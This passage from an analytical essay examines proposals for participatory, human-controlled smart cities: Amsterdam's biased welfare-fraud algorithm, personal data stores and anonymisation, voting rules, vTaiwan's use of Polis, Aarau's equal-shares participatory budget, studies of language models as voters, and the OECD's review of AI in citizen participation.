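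MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) explains more clearly what meaningful control requires. Officials need enough understanding to question a result, the authority to depart from it, and time to consider it. The time condition is useful because an official with 30 seconds for each file may understand the system and be free to overrule it, yet still approve nearly everything.

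The toolbox also gives more practical guidance than the paper on when to be careful. A city can use light safeguards for a program that transcribes meetings. For one that helps allocate housing or welfare, the toolbox recommends a human rights impact assessment, an independent review and consultation with the groups affected. Consultation may be difficult. According to UN-Habitat's *international guidelines on people centred smart cities* (2025), 51% of public authorities struggle to engage local communities, and only 20% of residents actively take part in smart-city projects.

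Amsterdam's experience shows why the option to stop matters. The city built a system called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for fraud investigation. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, early tests revealed bias, so officials adjusted the training data. In a pilot between June and August 2023, the system instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants. Amsterdam shelved it that November. That the system was unfair in use even though its designers had tried to make it fair is a serious problem for any approach that relies on getting the values right at the start, and it supports Stone's advice to keep revising.

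It is too early to know whether the toolbox improves decisions. U4SSC's *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities* names Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad as the first pilot cities and invites others to try the guidance in 2027. The UN's position on automation isn't entirely consistent. In July 2026 ITU published a guide to "autonomous cities" that increasingly manage services "with minimal human intervention", although the guide too calls for human oversight.

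Helbing and colleagues suggest giving everyone a limited number of vouchers over their lifetime, each of which would let them override a decision that an automated system would otherwise make about them. The vouchers are meant to preserve freedom of choice even when resources are scarce.

Vouchers that let people override an automated system could work well for matters of preference. Suppose a power company delays household appliances at peak times, and each household gets 12 vouchers a year. If people spread them evenly, about 3% of households would override the system on any given day, which the grid could probably absorb. But everyone might use one on Christmas Eve, so the company would need a plan for that.

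Vouchers are much less suitable for correcting mistakes. If a welfare system wrongly flags someone four times, that person would have to spend four vouchers to get the treatment others receive without spending any. The people whom a biased system harms most would run out first. They need a right to unlimited appeals. Vouchers also can't settle which of two patients gets the last hospital bed when both have a voucher.

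### Keeping data with residents

Helbing and colleagues want residents to control their personal data. Their proposed system works roughly as follows:

1. A person's phone or other device collects data about their movements, purchases and contacts, and ideally the data stay there.
2. A personal data store helps the person manage and analyse the data. They choose what to share, with whom, for what purpose and in how much detail.
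3. Sensors around the city combine readings before storing them, or delete them as soon as they have given local feedback.
4. Services are personalised on the person's own device, not on a company's or government's servers.

A city planning a bus route, for instance, could receive the number of trips between two districts without receiving anyone's travel history. Governments would have five duties:

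- ensure that people receive all data about them, including what organisations have inferred;
- let each person decide which organisations may use which data, for what purpose and for how long;
- provide everyone with a digital assistant that makes these choices manageable;
- require systems to be secure;
- punish misuse.

Helbing and colleagues expect organisations to compete for people's trust under these rules, because they would need it to get data.

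European data protection law already provides part of this. People can ask an organisation for a copy of their data, and regulators can fine it for misuse. But people have to ask each organisation separately, and public bodies can often process data without consent when they need it for a legal task. The proposal goes further, and in one respect too far, because the second duty, taken literally, would let residents refuse to show the tax office their income.

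Another difficulty is that much of a city's data never comes from residents' own devices. Chen (2025), in *The Role of Smart Cities in Ethical Design Framework*, cites a British network of more than 8,300 number-plate cameras that records about 30 million vehicle movements a day. Drivers can't keep those records at home, and even if the government sent them copies, the police would still have the originals.

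The digital assistant raises the problem of deference again. Most people won't want to judge hundreds of requests for data, so an AI system would learn their preferences and answer for them. Unless they check its choices now and then, they may have little more control than they do when they click "accept" on a website.

Combining data before storage is a good precaution, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. If ten households together used 50 kWh yesterday and nine of them used 44, anyone who can obtain both totals can work out that the tenth used 6. A secure system therefore has to limit the questions people can ask, or add random error to the answers.

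### From proposals to prototypes

Helbing and colleagues mention Solid, a platform for personal data stores started by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, as one attempt to provide such control. Some of them had also tried to build parts of the system. Nervousnet, which came out of the preparations for FuturICT, was meant to be a public sensor network that citizens would run together. By 2021 they were already describing it in the past tense, as a project that "aimed to develop" such a network. They point to its code but mention no city that used it.

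A successor project, FuturICT 2.0, added a reward system called Finance 4.0. Sensors or human witnesses would confirm benefits such as lower carbon emissions or recycling, and a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter, would track the rewards. Each kind of benefit would have its own currency, and exchanging one currency for another would carry a considerable fee or tax. The researchers built a demonstrator, but that isn't evidence that people would behave differently in a real economy.

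Helbing and his co-authors object to goal functions for reducing everything to one number, and Finance 4.0 avoids doing this with money. But someone would still have to decide how many units a recycled bottle earns and how high the exchange fee should be. The system would also need a record of who recycled the bottle, so rewarding more kinds of good behaviour would mean measuring more of what people do.

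Users of a shopping app from the European ASSET project enter how much they care about matters such as health, the environment and quality. The app compares these preferences with product data on the phone and ranks the products. This differs from a nudge because the shopper chooses the goals.

Thomas Asikis, Johannes Klinglmayr, Helbing and Evangelos Pournaras tested the app with shoppers in two supermarkets. *How value-sensitive design can empower sustainable consumption* (2021) reports that the shoppers became more aware of sustainability and shifted towards more sustainable products. This is better evidence than a demonstrator provides, because people were buying real groceries. But people who agree to try such an app probably care more about sustainability than most shoppers do, so the effect on others could be smaller. The app also depends on someone's judgement of which products are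 sustainable, and users can't correct a bad rating by stating their preferences more carefully.

### Measuring well-being without watching people

Helbing and colleagues recommend supplementing surveys with big data, which is in some tension with their defence of privacy. They argue that economic output is a poor measure of well-being and that surveys are too slow and coarse to show how neighbourhoods are changing. Their examples include estimating local economic development from phone records, forecasting flu from supermarket purchases and inferring happiness from social media. The data would be anonymised, and they call for every such project to be designed to protect privacy.

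Removing names isn't enough to make such data anonymous. If a city has 500,000 people spread evenly across 100 neighbourhoods, and they work and spend their evenings all over town, only about 50 of them live in one given neighbourhood and work in another. Knowing where one of those 50 spent Saturday evening is often enough to identify that person.

Real data are just as revealing. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. In a 2015 study of credit card records from 1.1 million people, de Montjoye and other colleagues found that four purchases singled out 90%. An observer would need to learn those four facts from another source, but a few social media posts could supply them.

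The authors' own data system suggests a better method, in which phones answer questions without handing over their records. Suppose a city wants to know what share of residents visited a park this week. Each phone answers truthfully half the time and otherwise gives a random yes or no. If the true share is *p*, the expected share of yes answers is:

0.25 + *p*/2

If 40% of the phones answer yes, the city can estimate that 30% of residents visited a park. But it can't tell from a single yes whether that phone's owner visited one, because a quarter of all answers are random yeses.

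The random answers that protect privacy also make the estimate less accurate. They typically put it off by about one percentage point with 10,000 phones and about nine points with 100. The method therefore works well for a whole city but badly for a few streets, although detail about small areas is one of the main reasons Helbing and his co-authors want big data. Even with better design, a city will still face some choice between collecting answers from more phones, accepting a less accurate estimate and giving up some privacy.

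Even perfectly anonymous measurements can be unacceptable. Helbing and his co-authors also give the example of using supermarket records to assess how immigrants are integrating. Such a study could lead officials to treat unfamiliar groceries as a sign of failed integration, even if it identified nobody. A personal data store protects individuals, so an immigrant who refused to share their shopping data would still be affected by the city's conclusions about immigrants in general. Stakeholder analysis would at least require the researchers to ask immigrants whether their food purchases are a sensible measure of integration.

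## Can digital participation produce good collective decisions?

A city that asks its residents what they value still has to turn thousands of answers into one decision. Helbing and colleagues propose democracy by design, which means building participation, deliberation and dispersed power into digital systems from the start. A city would first decide what kind of democracy it wants and then design its technology to support it.

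In *Democracy by Design*, Helbing, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) develop the idea, starting with how people form opinions. People need access to the facts, freedom from manipulation and the chance to speak without fear or censorship. They would rather teach people to judge sources than have AI systems filter out suspected falsehoods, because filters also remove some true statements and nobody can see what was removed. They want diverse opinions but not polarisation, in which people split into camps that dislike each other.

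### Four stages

Both papers propose much the same procedure:

1. **Independent exploration:** people look for information and solutions separately, without outside manipulation.
2. **Exchange:** they share what they found.
3. **Integration:** they deliberate and combine the proposals into better ones.
4. **Vote:** they choose among the combined proposals. In the 2021 version this happens only if they haven't already converged on one.

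Independence matters because it lets errors cancel out. Suppose 100 residents estimate how many cyclists use a street each day, and each is typically off by 100. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by about 10. Averaging won't remove the error if they have all read the same wrong figure.

Unlike the question of how many cyclists there are, the question of how to balance speed and clean air has no right answer. According to the 2021 paper, repeated interaction, suitably organised, "will naturally lead to" shared norms even among people with different preferences. That is plausible for a convention such as which side of a path to cycle on, where everyone gains from having a rule. It is much less plausible for a tram line that replaces parking spaces, so a vote will often be necessary.

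### The voting rule can decide the winner

Take the traffic plans from earlier: A is faster, B is cleaner, and C is the compromise that a weighted sum would never choose. Suppose 100 residents rank them as follows:

- 40 residents: A, C, B
- 35 residents: B, C, A
- 25 residents: C, B, A

If everyone votes only for their favourite plan, A wins with 40 votes. But 60 residents prefer B to A, and 60 prefer C to A, so A would lose a two-way vote against either plan. Between B and C, 65 residents prefer C.

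Helbing and his co-authors therefore recommend preferential voting, in which people express views on several options. This is good advice but not specific enough, because preferential rules can disagree with each other:

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first choices only | A, with 40 votes |
| Instant runoff | Drops the plan with the fewest first choices and passes its votes on | B, by 60 to 40 |
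| Borda count | Gives two points for a first choice and one for a second | C, with 125 points to B's 95 and A's 80 |

The instant runoff eliminates the compromise immediately because few people rank it first. Pairwise contests don't always produce a winner. If three equal groups rank the plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, every plan loses to another by two to one.

Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. The 2023 paper recommends quadratic voting when a large group might dominate a smaller one. Each person gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes for an option uses *n*² credits. With 100 credits, someone could cast ten votes for one plan or five votes for each of four.

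So choosing a voting rule is a political choice, much like choosing the weights in a goal function. The rule has an advantage over the weights because a city can choose it before anyone knows which plans will be on the ballot.

### Did Taiwan prove the method?

The 2021 paper says that Taiwan has held many successful mass online deliberations on a platform called Polis. It describes Polis as matching people who disagree and giving them the task of finding a compromise, but Polis doesn't pair anyone up. Participants read short statements by other people, click agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own. They can't reply to each other, which prevents most quarrels.

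Polis records each person's votes as a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then finds the directions in which the rows differ most, so that Polis can draw everyone as a point on a flat map. Another method, *k*-means, divides the points into groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre, recalculating the centres, and repeating until the groups stop changing. Helbing and colleagues think the map encourages people to write statements that will win votes from several groups.

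Polis can measure such common ground by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group accepts has less support overall but scores 0.49. Multiplying the rates protects minorities, but it also gives an organised minority something close to a veto, because a campaign that forms its own group can give any statement a low score by voting against it. The groups also need to be interpreted with some caution, because *k*-means divides people into groups even when their opinions vary smoothly.

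Taiwanese civic volunteers used Polis in vTaiwan, a consultation process that began in 2014 and dealt mostly with the digital economy. Its best-known topic was Uber. Participants who disagreed about the company agreed on matters such as insurance and licensing, and in 2016 the government created a category of app-based taxis with professional drivers. The dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after Taiwan raised the company's fines. It returned two months later with licensed car-rental firms. Another consultation preceded a law, passed in December 2017, that lets companies test financial technology under relaxed rules.

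According to the 2023 paper, 80% of vTaiwan's topics led to "decisive and successful government action". The paper links to vTaiwan's own website but doesn't list the topics or define "action". Action could include a draft bill that never passed, so the figure isn't the share of results that became law. It may also partly reflect the choice of topics, since ministries had reason to bring questions on which they already wanted to act.

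vTaiwan had no power to bind the government. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to create it, called this its main flaw in 2018. The process became much less active after that year, although its volunteers continued and in 2023 joined a project on public input into AI, with funding from OpenAI. Taiwan therefore shows that online deliberation can help a government with a well-chosen regulatory problem. It doesn't show that the method works for most public decisions, or that it does better than an ordinary consultation.

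### Aarau's budget

Better evidence comes from Aarau, a small Swiss city where residents decided in 2023 how to spend 50,000 francs. Pournaras, Majumdar and co-authors including Helbing studied the vote in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025). Pournaras summarises the results in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025).

Residents of Aarau proposed more than 160 ideas, and 33 reached the ballot. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. The city chose the winners by the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Most cities with participatory budgets instead fund the most popular projects until the money runs out.

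For example, suppose 100 voters have 10,000 francs to spend, or 100 francs each. A playground costs 9,000 francs and has 65 supporters. Sixty of them also want benches and a bicycle repair station, at 3,000 francs each. The other 40 voters, including the playground's remaining five supporters, want a garden and a concert, at 2,000 francs each. The usual rule funds the playground, which leaves too little for any other project. Under equal shares, the playground's supporters have only 6,500 francs between them, so it isn't funded. Instead, the 60 voters pay for the benches and the repair station, and the 40 pay for the garden and the concert. Every voter gets two projects they wanted, though 65 of them also wanted the playground.

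In Aarau, the method of equal shares funded 17 projects, whereas the usual rule would have funded seven from the same ballots. It replaced two expensive projects, the third and sixth most popular, with 12 cheaper ones. Pournaras reports that the outcome satisfied the preferences of 75% of citizens instead of 50%, and that five districts got more projects.

The researchers surveyed 3,593 people before the vote and 808 afterwards. After voting, 26% more people preferred the new method and 44% more found it fairer. Pournaras attributes the shift to altruism and willingness to compromise. This is encouraging, but many people dropped out between the surveys, and those who stayed were probably more interested in the process. No comparison group voted under the usual rule, so taking part in a well-publicised experiment may explain some of the change. The seven-project result is hypothetical, because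 residents knew the rule when they proposed projects and might have proposed and voted differently under another one.

In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, a laboratory experiment by Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), 180 Zurich students voted on 24 projects in six ballot formats. The students most often recommended ranking five projects. They also compared the results of two counting rules, labelled neutrally as "Method A" and "Method B", and judged one of them, equal shares, fairer after receiving an explanation. But the city budget was fictional, so the outcome did not affect them.

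Equal shares also has some support from outside Helbing's circle. In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) recounted 35 budgets and found that equal shares did better on every measure of fairness, though total voter satisfaction was slightly lower. However, Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras found in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) that equal shares tends to drop one of the four most popular projects. According to Pournaras, welfare, education and culture gain, while infrastructure and sustainable development lose because they cost more. That is a problem for anyone who, like Helbing, wants participation to make cities more sustainable. Pournaras suggests funding large projects in stages, which could work for a network of bicycle lanes but not for a bridge.

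### Who takes part?

Only 12% of Aarau's eligible residents voted (1,703 of 14,310), although the city had opened the vote to immigrants and teenagers. Equal shares gives each voter the same influence, but it can't help people who don't vote. If two districts have 1,000 residents each, and 200 vote in one and 50 in the other, the first district's voters control 80% of the money.

Low turnout also helps organised groups. If a club had brought 170 members to the polls in Aarau, they would have made up about 10% of the voters but little more than 1% of the eligible residents, and would have directed about 5,000 francs. The method of equal shares at least limits the club's part of the budget to its share of the voters. Under the usual rule, a group that concentrates its votes on one expensive project can sometimes take most of the budget.

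Many people lack the time to participate. Reading 33 proposals for two minutes each takes over an hour. Yang and colleagues note that the Estonian city of Tartu capped its ballot at 25 projects after finding that fewer choices could raise participation.

Another solution is to give a few people more time. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes the Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, where 38 residents assessed 121 cultural proposals. They deliberated in groups, each responsible for one kind of impact, and then voted individually with points. The algorithm gave budgets to both the residents and the groups, so the discussions directly affected the count. The committee awarded 43 projects a total of 378,901 francs, more than seven times Aarau's budget. This process comes closer to the four stages than an ordinary ballot does, but 38 people decided for the whole city.

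### Language models as voters

*LLM Voting* (2024), which Helbing co-wrote, bears on whether AI systems could vote for people who stay at home. It compared language models with human voters in a participatory budgeting experiment. The models differed from people in how many projects they approved, how consistent they were across ballot formats and how much self-interest they showed. Giving the models personas, which described particular voters, helped to predict voting patterns, but their choices were still biased and less diverse than people's.

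In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested how errors by artificial voters affect results. Pournaras reports that they built more than 50,000 artificial voters from the profiles of real ones and used them in 363 scenarios covering participatory budgets and national elections. These errors changed the winners less under equal shares and similar methods than under the usual rule. Part of this advantage may be arithmetic, because one changed winner is a smaller share of a list of 17 projects than of a list of seven.

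The models included GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The much stronger models of 2026 may predict people's votes better, but the main problem would remain. If one model voted for all 12,607 people who abstained in Aarau, it would cast more than seven votes for every human one. Those votes would share the model's errors, just as residents who had read the same wrong figure would share a mistake. Some people also abstain deliberately. A better use of models is to give advice, such as explaining the 33 projects or listing their costs, provided that people still make the choice.

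### Participation without power

The broadest outside review is the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a joint study with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It covers 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. The cases came from desk research, and the OECD warns that they aren't representative of such projects.

The review's chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* gives good examples of AI saving labour. In Britain, a consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts about three months. A government tool called Consult sped up the work by sorting responses into themes, though it had difficulty detecting themes it had missed. More than 18,000 people used Polis in a Finnish consultation in 2024, and about 6,000 used it to comment on the draft recommendations of Austria's climate assembly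 in 2022.

Such figures show that many people will take part, but not that anyone in government listens. In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation, a lower share than two years earlier. The review concludes that no digital tool, including AI, can create the missing link between participation and decisions. This seems right, because a ministry that ignores 300 comments can just as easily ignore a good summary of 30,000. Aarau avoided the problem by letting the vote decide, but the budget was only about 3.50 francs per eligible resident.

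*Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*, the chapter on risks in the OECD's review, reports that 32 of the 50 cases were pilots or one-off efforts. It warns that campaigners could flood a consultation with AI-written comments, and that governments might treat simulated citizens as a substitute for real ones. The review's executive summary recommends keeping low-tech alternatives for people with limited digital access.

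### What did Co-Evolving City Life find?

According to CORDIS's *Decentralised solutions for resilient cities*, the central question of Helbing's project Co-Evolving City Life was whether a decentralised, participatory approach could compete with a fully centralised one in efficiency and sustainability, or even outperform it. The European Research Council supported the project with about €2.5 million.

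According to the project's final public report on CORDIS, which covers the months to September 2025, the team built its own air-quality sensor and held workshops in which citizen scientists helped collect and interpret the readings. It presented its work at a Zurich science festival that drew more than 20,000 visitors. It also produced a digital twin of Barcelona's traffic, a virtual-reality street for behavioural experiments and several open-source tools.

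The report says the team completed everything it had planned and calls the resulting methods "validated", but it gives no measured comparison between a participatory city and a centrally managed one. The closest it comes is a tool for comparing self-organising traffic lights with lights that use machine learning, and that comparison doesn't test local against central control.

The project's publications come closer to an answer on particular points. CORDIS lists *Empowering minorities and everyone in participatory budgeting* (2024), in which Dino Carpentras, Regula Hänggli Fricker and Helbing simulate individual voters, and *Democratizing Traffic Control in Smart Cities* (2024), by Korecki, Dailisan, Yang and Helbing. Other papers cover citizens' monitoring of indoor air and the calibration of cheap sensors. None of the listed titles refers to a trial that ran comparable districts in the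 two ways.

The air-quality work would have suited such a trial. With the same budget, experts could choose the measures against pollution in some of a city's districts, and residents with their own sensors could choose them in others. After two years, official monitors could show where the air had improved more, and a survey could show which residents thought the decisions were fair.
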